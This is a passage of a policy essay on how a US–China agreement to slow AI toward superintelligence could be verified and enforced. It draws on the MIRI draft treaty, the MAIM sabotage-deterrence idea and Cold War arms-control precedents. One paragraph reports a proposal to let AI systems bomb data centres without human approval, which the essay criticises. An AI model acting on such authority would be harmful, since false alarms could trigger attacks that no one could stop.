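A government can also only withhold what it currently supplies. Washington already keeps its best chips from China, so it has less left to withhold. If an accord relaxed the controls in return for Chinese restraint, China would have more to lose by cheating. But chip companies would also have more to lose, and would lobby against any penalty. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the researcher Tom Davidson cites Nvidia's successful lobbying against export controls as a warning of this.

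### Withdrawal

Withdrawing from the accord would end it, so withdrawal is more useful as a threat than as a response to cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that little beyond this threat is needed, because the prospect of a race to superintelligence "may be enforcement enough" once leaders understand how dangerous a race would be for everyone.

The threat of starting an AI race may deter cheating if both governments fear a race equally. But a leader who expects to win will not fear it much. A government that dreads a race will struggle to convince anyone that it would start one, so the side that takes the danger more seriously has the weaker threat.

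Under the MIRI draft, a state must give 12 months' notice before leaving. During that time it must hand over or disable its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. This would stop a state from using the treaty to build up its industry and then leaving. But it would also make withdrawal useless to a state whose rival had cheated, because that state would have to give up its own chips to leave.

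### Placing assets within the other side's reach

In *AI 2040*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence. When either country builds data centres after the deal, it gives the other the means to destroy them, much as medieval rulers sometimes exchanged hostages to guarantee a treaty.

In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo describes two arrangements that would let each side respond if the other cheated. Under the first, new American chips would need a regular code from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips would need one from the United States. Under the second, the United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them.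 Kokotajlo expects that the staff would wreck the chips before the rival could take them, so neither side would have them. Seizing the data centres would be less likely to start a world war than firing missiles at ones just outside Washington.

The arrangement addresses a problem that the deal creates. The two countries keep building data centres while they hold back their software, so they could race much faster if the deal collapsed. Davidson uses the scenario's estimates to calculate how much faster. Total computing power grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes AI development about five times faster once the race restarts. An advance that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the race restarted in 2033, or less than a day in 2040.

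Davidson doubts that the threat would work. Detecting a breach might take days, which could already be too long, and the cheat could have disabled the shutdown codes or sent troops to guard its buildings. He worries most that the injured government would decide not to destroy anything. In nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation restrains a country from attacking first, but here it would protect the cheat, because the country enforcing the deal would have to attack first.

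China would have an extra reason to hesitate. The scenario lets each country keep its older chips in storage, out of its rival's reach. In 2040 the United States has 35% of the world's computing power and China has 20%, but the United States has 80% of what is in storage and China only 8%. If each side destroyed the other's new data centres, the American advantage would grow from less than two to one to ten to one. (The plan also puts chip factories and robots within the rival's reach, so by then enforcing the deal could mean destroying most of the physical economy.)

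Kokotajlo replies that the losses are deliberate. If governments could destroy data centres without losing much, they would threaten to do it over every tariff. He thinks they should do it only to prevent something worse, and use ordinary diplomacy for the rest. He accepts that a rival might not act if a dangerous project seemed likely to turn out well, but he thinks several years of slower AI development would still have left the world better off.

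This leaves a wide gap between diplomacy and destruction. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises the plan for having no agreed procedure to settle disputes before they reach destruction, and asks whether it amounts to a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis. The critic adds that leaders might choose destruction for reasons unrelated to AI, such as their economy depending less on AI chips than their rival's. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be better than the current situation, and invited suggestions.

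The MIRI draft mentions a partial remedy: hardware locks that need several governments' approval to keep a chip running. If approvals expired every week, the government that caught the other cheating could withhold them from one data centre, then from ten, and restore them when the breach ended. Unlike wrecking a data centre, this penalty would be reversible, as the law of countermeasures requires. It would work only if neither side could secretly remove the locks.

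The host countries would also have a say. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the plan treats them as convenient locations when they have their own interests and bargaining power. Kokotajlo thinks some would welcome the role because they too could seize or destroy whatever was on their soil. Each superpower would therefore have to trust its host as well as its rival.

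### Deterrence by sabotage

A state may not need its rival's permission to threaten the rival's data centres. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one great power were about to gain control of the world through superintelligence (in the researchers' sense), any other would sabotage the project first. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

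One side could escalate from spying on the other's AI projects to covertly interfering with training runs, then to open cyberattacks and finally to physical attacks on data centres. To keep the stand-off stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to tell each other about these steps in advance, build large data centres far from cities, and accept some inspection. The simplest version of this arrangement needs no treaty, but if it works, it could also support one.

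Among the proposal's many critics, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation argue that sabotage may not deter, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. If success were worth 100 and a failed attempt wasted 5, to use invented numbers, trying would be worthwhile whenever the chance of escaping sabotage was above about 5%. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the cheat would also have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and that its rivals would keep escalating. This would make cheating less attractive, but much of the deterrence would then come from the threat of a wider conflict rather than from the sabotage itself.

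David Abecassis, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, thinks AI systems that design their own successors might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections range from months to years, and that governments could agree on earlier warning signs.

A rival's progress is also hard to see, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could lead to war by mistake, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They have a point, though officials who have announced that they will sabotage dangerous projects are under more pressure to act on weak evidence than officials who have not.

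The threat also depends on laboratories staying vulnerable. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if leading projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja think most laboratories have lax security that would take a long time to fix. But both governments have good reasons to fix it, since the security that keeps terrorists from stealing a model also keeps out foreign saboteurs.

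Covert sabotage is a poor way to restore compliance. Hendrycks and Khoja say their scheme works even if the victim cannot identify the attacker. Anonymous sabotage can delay a project, but large training runs break down constantly anyway, and a government that mistakes sabotage for faulty hardware will not know it is being punished. The Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli weapon, destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

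### Article XII of the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft would make some attacks lawful between its members. Article XII allows a state to take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence or about to start. These actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in an emergency, a state must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

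An attacking state must publicly explain its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. In return, the other members promise not to treat a measured attack as a provocation or retaliate. Scher and colleagues say that similar agreements often leave threats of attack unspoken. They prefer to state the threats openly, so that everyone knows the consequences of a breach and there are rules against misuse.

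The draft relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack. Training a model is not an armed attack, and governments have long disagreed about how early a threatened state may strike. The draft's military precedents are the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iran in 2025, and neither country had nuclear weapons. An American president might use Article XII against a small state, but it is much harder to imagine one bombing a data centre in China and trusting Beijing to keep its promise not to retaliate. Article XII is therefore most credible against other countries, and adds little to deterrence between the US and China, which nuclear weapons already complicate.

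### Who decides what counts as a breach?

In the MIRI draft, disputes go to an Executive Council, which at first consists only of the United States and China. The council can demand more monitoring, require a state to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend Protective Actions. But according to MIRI's *Summary*, it acts by unanimous consensus, so the accused government can block a finding against itself or a surprise inspection, which also needs the council's approval. A government that bombed its rival's data centre could likewise veto any finding that it had acted wrongly.

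The draft therefore gives both governments all the monitoring data and lets each run its own verification. Each would judge the other, and they could honestly disagree. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that tests of its abilities are imprecise. No instrument can show that a line of research has become too dangerous in the way that radar can show a missile is in the air. In *AI 2040*, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on models that keep learning while people use them. American and Chinese regulators have seen the same research, but the Americans want to ban the method and the Chinese think it is fine. The two presidents settle the dispute by bargaining and threatening each other.

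A joint commission could be useful even without the power to find either side guilty of cheating. It could agree in advance on how to count operations, ask for missing records and send a mixed team of engineers to a site. It could also publish the facts both sides accept and exactly where they disagree. These steps would resolve many suspicions, because strange readings often have innocent causes.

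An accord could also penalise a refusal to admit inspectors, because everyone can see a refusal, while it may be unclear for months whether a data centre trained a forbidden model. The MIRI draft gives a state 24 hours to open a site once the council has approved an inspection. An accord could go further by allowing a small number of inspections without approval, with a penalty for refusing one that would apply unless both governments agreed to lift it. The World Trade Organization used a similar rule. It adopted its judges' rulings unless every member, including the winner, wanted to reject them, so the loser could not block a ruling alone. The penalty for refusing an inspection would have to be small, because a government may be protecting other secrets rather than hiding a violation.

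### False alarms

Automatic penalties are attractive because they leave no time for excuses, but false alarms trigger them too. Suppose monitors check 200 data centres every month, and each check has a 1% chance of reporting a breach that never happened. Even if nobody cheats, there will be two false alarms in an average month. The chance of a month with none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so an agreement that was suspended for a month after any alarm would be suspended most of the time.

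Requiring two or three independent checks to agree reduces false alarms, but the monitors miss more real breaches. If each check has a 90% chance of spotting a real breach, the chance that all of them spot it is 81% with two checks and about 73% with three.

| Checks that must agree | False penalties expected in ten years | Chance of at least one | Chance of spotting a real breach in a given month |
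|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | Almost 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 91% | 81% |
| 3 | 0.024 | 2.4% | 73% |

Two checks would be enough for a penalty that suspended one obligation for a month. They would trigger it by mistake two or three times in ten years, which would be annoying but reversible. If the penalty were the destruction of data centres, the same system would have a 91% chance of destroying some by mistake in that time. A third check would reduce the risk to 2.4%, provided that nothing, such as a new type of chip, caused errors in all three at once. So a mild penalty can be automatic, but people need to examine the evidence before a severe one, even though that takes time.

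Davidson suggests automating the most severe penalty, destroying data centres, because presidents might hesitate to order it. As stocks of chips grow, he proposes, governments could let highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres without human approval when they detect a breach. This would make the threat more credible, but nobody could stop an attack that began with a false alarm. It would also break even the loosest of Bessent's three versions of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI.

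## What do the US–Soviet arms agreements show?

The United States and the Soviet Union, and later Russia, limited each other's weapons for more than fifty years without a common enforcer. They kept some of their agreements and broke others. In several cases one side cheated for years while the treaty stayed in force.

### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans making or storing germs and toxins "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The convention does not provide for inspections. A government that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States and Russia each have a veto.

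The United States gave up little by joining the convention, because President Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. Soviet leaders signed it and then secretly expanded their programme. They hid much of the work inside Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked for an explanation, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, an explanation that some American scientists found plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.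 Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits broke down within a few years.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too, and changed his mind only after touring American sites in 1991. The lack of inspections let the Soviet Union cheat and also allowed Soviet officials to believe that they were only keeping up with the Americans.

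The Biological Weapons Convention is still in force. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for it, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because inspectors might learn American companies' secrets. Washington still accuses Russia of keeping an offensive programme.

### Silos, interceptors and a radar

In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements on long-range missiles. One was the five-year freeze on launchers that Downs and his colleagues consider shallow. The other, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, let each country defend only two areas against missiles, with at most 100 interceptors in each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one area. The reasoning behind these limits was that a country facing a strong defence would build more missiles to get through it.

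Neither agreement provided for inspections. Each side used its own satellites, sensors and intelligence (its *national technical means*) to check the other's compliance. Each also promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or hide its weapons from it. A US–Soviet *Memorandum of Understanding* set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where officials could raise suspicions in private.

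The commission was good at clearing up honest doubts. In 1973 American satellites detected the Soviet Union digging silos of an unfamiliar design, which could have been a breach of the freeze. Soviet officials explained that the silos were for launch-control equipment, and by 1977 the Americans had seen enough to agree. Soviet officials also complained about the large shelters that American crews put over missile silos during building work, and the Americans made the shelters smaller.

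The Soviet Union had much less success with the Krasnoyarsk radar, which was far too big to hide and took years to build. American satellites found it in 1983, while it was still under construction, and Washington soon accused Moscow of a violation. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space. In 1987 it let a group of American congressmen walk around the site, and in 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the breach. The radar never went into service.

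The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted to build defences that the treaty banned, not because of cheating. Russia stayed in the main treaty on long-range missiles and negotiated another one, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* (2026).

### Inspectors at the missile bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By the deadline of 1 June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Of these, 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American.

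Satellites did most of the checking until the 1980s, when the treaties began to also require the two sides to exchange data and admit inspectors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. By June 1994, Americans had carried out 749 INF inspections at Soviet and former Soviet sites, and Soviet and Russian inspectors had carried out 554 at American ones, according to the Federation of American Scientists. They counted the missiles, watched crews destroy them and came back at short notice to check that no others had appeared. Each side also kept a permanent watch on the gates of one of the other's missile factories. Because the ban was total, even one such missile would have been a breach.

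Many of the missiles covered by the INF Treaty were in third countries, including West Germany and Czechoslovakia, so US and Soviet inspectors needed those countries' consent as well, according to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*.

The treaty allowed 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, then 15, then 10, and none after the middle of 2001. Russia probably began developing the 9M729, a cruise missile that breached the treaty, in the mid-2000s. The timing suggests a link, but no public evidence shows that the end of inspections caused the breach, and inspectors at declared sites might well have missed a secret missile anyway.

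*Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2018) explains how Russia exploited a gap in the treaty's rules. The treaty allowed a country to test a missile at long range from a fixed launcher if it planned to put the missile on ships or aircraft. Russia tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher at a range well over 500 kilometres, then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at a range under 500 kilometres. Each test could pass as legal, but together they gave Russia a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

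American officials noticed suspicious Russian missile activity as early as 2008, raised it with Russia in 2013 and made a public accusation in July 2014, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. Russia acknowledged that the missile existed only after the United States published its name in late 2017, and then said that it could not fly 500 kilometres, the shortest range the treaty banned. Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, complained that Russian officials also kept asking for more evidence to work out how the Americans had found the missile. The treaty's commission met in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve the dispute. In January 2019 Russia offered to put the missile on display, but the United States replied that seeing it would not show how far it could fly.

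By then the United States had started research on a similar missile and announced economic penalties against the organisations involved. Russia kept the 9M729. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Russian cheating was one reason for the withdrawal. Another was Trump's complaint that China, which never joined the treaty, was free to build such missiles.

Coats believed that Russia wanted "to keep the United States constrained" while it built its own force. In the example of the two governments that comply or cheat, this is the payoff of 5 that a government gets from cheating until the other side reacts. Washington could tolerate the violation for years because the stakes were modest. Jim Mattis, Trump's defense secretary, said in 2017 that it gave Russia no significant military advantage.

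### New START

New START, which the two countries signed in 2010, gave each of them three limits:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed long-range missiles and bombers;
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers;
- 800 missile launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

The last limit was meant to slow a breakout, because a country with hundreds of spare launchers could quickly load them with stored missiles. The negotiators also preferred easily checked rules to exact ones. Each bomber counted as one warhead, although it could carry up to 20, because both sides normally kept bomber weapons in storage, where inspectors would not see them.

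Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. At a missile base, the host declared how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads, so the inspectors learned the number but not the design. Cankaya and colleagues' device would similarly let a verifier check declared computing without reading it.

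Ten missiles a year is a small sample. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country had 500 missiles and secretly put three extra warheads on 25 of them. Ten random inspections a year would have a 40% chance of picking at least one of the 25 in the first year, and 64% over two years. The cheating might well go undetected for a while, but the 75 extra warheads would add less than 5% to the country's limit. Loading a large number of extra warheads would have been much riskier.

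For about nine years this worked well. Both sides used all 18 inspections in 2011, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. They paused inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia barred them in August 2022, six months after invading Ukraine (Bugos 2022, *U.S. Conditions Talks on New START Inspections*). In February 2023 Russia suspended the treaty but said it would keep to the limits. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*, Russia's conditions for returning were that the United States end its support for Ukraine and that arms talks include France and Britain.

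The United States called the Russian suspension of the treaty illegal and stopped sending Russia data on American missiles. The U.S. State Department (2023) described these countermeasures as proportionate and reversible, and offered to drop them if Russia complied. They followed the legal rules closely but did not bring Russia back into compliance. Russia had suspended the treaty over a war, and regaining American missile data mattered far less to it than winning that war.

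Satellites could still do some of the monitoring. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expresses "high confidence" that Russia did not go far above the limits in 2024. But it says Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year, which the United States couldn't determine without inspections.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The treaty could be extended only once, for five years, and the United States and Russia had done so in 2021. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year, but Trump wanted a better treaty that included China. Russia has since said that it will respect the limits as long as the United States does, but an American official said he knew of no such agreement, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits the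 two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

### Rules for ships

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 limits how American and Soviet sailors behave but does not limit their weapons. During the 1960s, the two navies' ships had bumped each other and their aircraft had made threatening passes. The agreement requires ships to keep clear of each other and of the other side's formations, and bans simulated attacks, such as aiming guns or torpedo tubes at a foreign ship. *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* notes that Washington insisted on leaving out submarines that hunt other submarines. These submarines depend on stealth, so rules for them would have been hard to check, and following the rules would have compromised that stealth.

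The crew of the other ship sees a breach directly, so neither side needs a satellite to detect one. The navies report incidents through their attachés, and the agreement provides for a yearly meeting to review complaints. Incidents became less common but did not stop. In February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. Moscow argued that the Americans were in Soviet waters, where the agreement does not apply. The next year the two governments agreed on how to interpret the law of passage through territorial waters.

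The Incidents at Sea Agreement has outlasted every treaty that limited the two countries' missiles, despite what the U.S. Naval Institute describes as an overshadowed start. Its fiftieth anniversary came three months after the invasion of Ukraine, and the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) predicted no vodka toasts like those of ten years earlier. The agreement mostly requires what a sensible captain would do anyway, since ramming another ship endangers his own. The US–China incident channel could last for the same reason. But the US and Soviet navies agreed on specific forbidden acts, while Washington and Beijing have not yet said what counts as an AI incident.

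### Why some lasted longer than others

The missile treaties worked best when they limited things that are easy to count. Warheads are small and hard to count, so the early treaties mostly limited silos, submarines and bombers as a rough measure of how many warheads they could carry. There is no similar way to estimate a country's stock of biological weapons.

Breakout was also slow. Russia needed about a decade to develop and deploy the 9M729 missile, and Mattis still did not think it changed much. A few dozen extra warheads would have changed even less, because each side could already destroy the other.

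Rough equality between the two arsenals also helped. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026), the talks behind the 1972 agreements began after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up in long-range nuclear weapons. But the cuts did not have to be equal. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

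Standing commissions seem useful mainly while both sides want the treaty. They settled the argument over silo shelters, but they could not make Russia tell the truth about the 9M729 missile, and after 2022 Russia refused to attend New START's commission.

Politics could also explain much of this record. The deepest cuts and the admission about Krasnoyarsk came while Mikhail Gorbachev was trying to end the Cold War. New START had countable weapons, slow breakout, near-equal forces and a commission, but it still broke down over Ukraine. With so few cases, nobody can separate the effect of good design from the effect of leaders who wanted agreement. Taiwan is the obvious worry for an AI accord, which could work as intended for years and still collapse within days of a blockade.

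### Can inspectors count chips like missiles?

Some researchers think AI is fairly well suited to arms control. Scher and colleagues argue that checking limits on training is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier model needs thousands of them. Large data centres are also about as hard to hide as missile bases. Scher and Thiergart's scheme for tracking AI chips would work in much the same way as New START's system for tracking missiles. Under that treaty, every missile had a unique identifier, and Russia gave 48 hours' notice before a new one left the factory at Votkinsk.

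In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) also expect verification to rely on tracking computing power, and they suggest the Joint Verification Experiment as a model. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site to compare ways of checking a 1974 treaty that limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country had ratified the treaty, partly because of American doubts about verification. Both ratified it in 1990, after agreeing on better checks. Washington and Beijing could likewise test their verification devices at one ordinary data centre in each country, long before they agree on any limit.

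The comparison with missiles is weak because better algorithms let the same chips do more, which steadily weakens a limit on chips. A missile that could carry ten warheads in 2011 could still carry ten in 2026, so a limit on missiles stayed as strict. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 16 of these chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But if the computing needed fell by two-thirds a year, the illustrative rate used earlier, then after three years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in about 67 days. To address this, Scher and colleagues' draft restricts research on algorithms as well as chips, but research, like biological weapons, is harder to inspect than missiles in silos.

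### Private companies and civilian uses

The US and Soviet governments owned the missiles that their agreements limited. When Washington promised to keep no more than 700 missiles and bombers deployed, it knew where each one was and could order its officers to remove it. Private ownership does not rule out inspections. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors watched a factory in Utah that belonged to an American company, Hercules. But Hercules made missile parts for one customer, the US government, which had decided to stop buying them. AI companies have millions of customers and would lose money if a limit held back their next model, so they have more reason than Hercules did to break an accord and to lobby against signing one.

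Civilian use was also a minor issue for missiles, because weapons like the Pershing II had no commercial purpose. The biological convention had to protect work on vaccines and medicines, so it restricted the purposes for which biological agents could be held instead of banning the agents themselves. The Soviet Union disguised its weapons work as activities the convention protected. An accord that banned "dangerous" AI and allowed the rest would have the same weakness. A limit on the size of training runs would be easier to check, but it would also restrict some harmless models.

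A more hopeful precedent is the *permissive action link*, a lock that prevents anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), the United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union to make an accidental or unauthorised launch less likely. Unlike these locks, which don't make a bomb more powerful, many AI safety methods also make AI more useful. For example, developers can use a test of a model's hacking ability to train a model to hack better. RAND therefore thinks it safer to cooperate on matters such as incident reports and risk-management procedures. Sharing even the locks had risks, and the United States refused to give them to Pakistan because it feared that safer weapons would encourage Pakistan to keep them closer to launch.

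### Software that copies freely

After Soviet crews destroyed all 654 SS-20 missiles, inspectors could be fairly sure that those missiles were gone. But a trained model is a file, so a developer can delete it in front of an inspector and keep a copy on a few hard drives, which the inspector can't detect by counting objects.

Knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon also copies easily, but arms control has survived because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Chips play a similar role in AI, though the comparison works better for training than for finished models, which need far fewer chips. An agreement that prevents a model from being trained therefore has a precedent in the missile treaties, while one that requires a country to give up a model it already has looks much more like the Biological Weapons Convention.

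### Years to respond, or months

Even in the successful cases, the two governments took years to deal with a breach.

| Breach | First signs seen abroad | How it ended | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Anthrax deaths, 1979 | Russian admission, 1992 | 13 years |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Satellite images, 1983 | Soviet admission, 1989 | 6 years |
| 9M729 missile | Suspicious activity, 2008 | End of the INF Treaty, 2019 | 11 years |
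| Refusal of New START inspections | The refusal itself, 2022 | Expiry, 2026 | 3½ years |

With the payoffs used earlier, a reaction that takes 11 years deters only a government whose d is at least 0.94. A breach of an AI accord that took that long to resolve would outlast many generations of models. Officials may have been slow partly because delay carried little risk, and they might move faster if they thought a rival was months from superintelligence (in the researchers' sense). But the technical work and the arguments about it would still take time, so the critics of the analogy have the stronger case on speed.

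### Unequal computing power

The nuclear talks of November 2026 show how unequal arsenals make it harder to agree on limits. On 19 November Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to AP's *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). They did not agree to any limits. According to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has less reason to accept a cap because it has a little over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. China has never joined a treaty that limits its long-range nuclear weapons, and the Pentagon expects it to have 1,000 warheads by 2030, according to *The End of New START*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit.

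China is behind in AI chips too. A freeze at present levels would preserve the American advantage, so Beijing would probably reject it. An equal ceiling that left China room to grow would constrain the United States first, so Washington would probably reject that.

The INF Treaty is the best evidence that a lopsided deal is possible, but NATO had to build up its own missiles first to get it. In 1979 NATO members doubted that Moscow would negotiate away its SS-20 missiles unless it faced a similar threat, so they decided to put 108 Pershing II missiles and 464 cruise missiles in Western Europe while offering talks. The Americans began deploying them in 1983, and the two sides signed the treaty in 1987. If Chinese leaders reason as NATO did, they will want many more chips before they discuss a limit on them. Washington could offer to relax its export controls in return for an earlier deal,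 but that would give up part of the lead that makes Bessent willing to talk.

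## What do earlier bargains between Washington and Beijing show?

The United States and China have made many promises that each had to enforce on its own people. Five of them resemble parts of an AI accord. They concern commercial hacking, trade, company audits, fentanyl and military hotlines. Beijing kept some of these promises well and others badly, and Washington's record is also mixed.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

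In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack to steal trade secrets or other intellectual property for the benefit of their own companies, or "knowingly support" anyone who did, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). They also agreed to hold talks on cybercrime twice a year and to set up a hotline. The pledge did not cover ordinary spying, so it still allowed either government to steal a fighter jet design for its air force. Obama (2015) said the US government did not steal secrets for commercial gain anyway, so by his account Washington gave up nothing.

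Neither side could inspect the other, so the best public evidence comes from companies that investigate break-ins. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted 262 successful intrusions between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that the company suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reports that intrusions by such groups had fallen by 90% in two years. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) adds that FireEye tracked 60 to 70 groups in 2013 but found only 13 breaking into American, European and Japanese companies in the nine months after the pledge.

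But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, and FireEye suggests several other causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officers who used state resources for their own ends, security companies were publishing the hackers' methods, and the United States had indicted five Chinese army officers in May 2014. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, also pointed to the indictments, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, denied that FireEye's figures proved the deal was working. The hackers may also have become harder to spot. FireEye saw only part of the world's networks, and it described the remaining attacks as fewer but more focused.

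American pressure probably contributed to both the fall and the pledge. Newspapers reported in August 2015 that Washington was preparing sanctions, and Xi sent a senior security official to negotiate shortly before the summit.

In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese hackers with breaking into firms that manage other companies' computer systems, and through them into clients in at least a dozen countries. Prosecutors alleged the men worked with China's Ministry of State Security. In the speech *Deputy Attorney General Rod J. Rosenstein Announces Charges Against Chinese Hackers*, Rosenstein said this violated the 2015 commitment. China denied the charges, and no court has tried the two men. According to *U.S. Charges China Intelligence Officers Over Hacking Companies and Agencies*, a press report reposted by Miller Politics, the administration shelved a plan to sanction Chinese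 organisations that had benefited from the hacking, for fear of upsetting trade talks. If so, Washington believed China had broken its promise and had a penalty ready, but gave priority to the trade talks.

The pledge's wording would have made the question hard to test fairly in any case. As with the ban on biological weapons, whether an act is forbidden depends on its purpose, and FireEye notes that some stolen data, such as navigation technology, could serve military and commercial purposes equally well.

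### The Phase One trade deal

After two years of tariffs, Trump and Vice-Premier Liu He signed a trade agreement on 15 January 2020. Officials called it Phase One because they expected more agreements to follow (Congressional Research Service, *Section 301 and China*, 2026). China promised to change its rules on intellectual property, technology transfer, farm goods and finance. It also promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over 2020 and 2021 than it would have at the 2017 rate.

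The agreement had no neutral judge. A complaint would move up from officials to deputies and then to the US Trade Representative and the Chinese vice-premier. If they could not settle it, the complaining side could impose a proportionate penalty. The other side could not retaliate if it thought the penalty was imposed in good faith, and its only remedy if it thought otherwise was to leave the agreement. A US–China accord on AI might well have a similar procedure.

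Trade statistics made it easy to check whether China met its purchase targets. According to *Initiation of Section 301 Investigation* (2025), a notice from the Office of the US Trade Representative, China promised purchases worth more than $535 billion and fell short by more than $217 billion. It therefore bought roughly $318 billion, or about 59% of what it had promised. China would have spent $335 billion by keeping to its 2017 level, so it bought none of the extra $200 billion it had promised.

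The pandemic and the grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX explain some of the shortfall, and many economists had thought the targets unrealistic from the start. China's commerce ministry denies breaking the agreement and told Washington not to "shift blame" (Wang, 2026, *China dismisses US remarks on phase-one trade deal*). There is no judge to settle the dispute, so each side can go on believing its own account.

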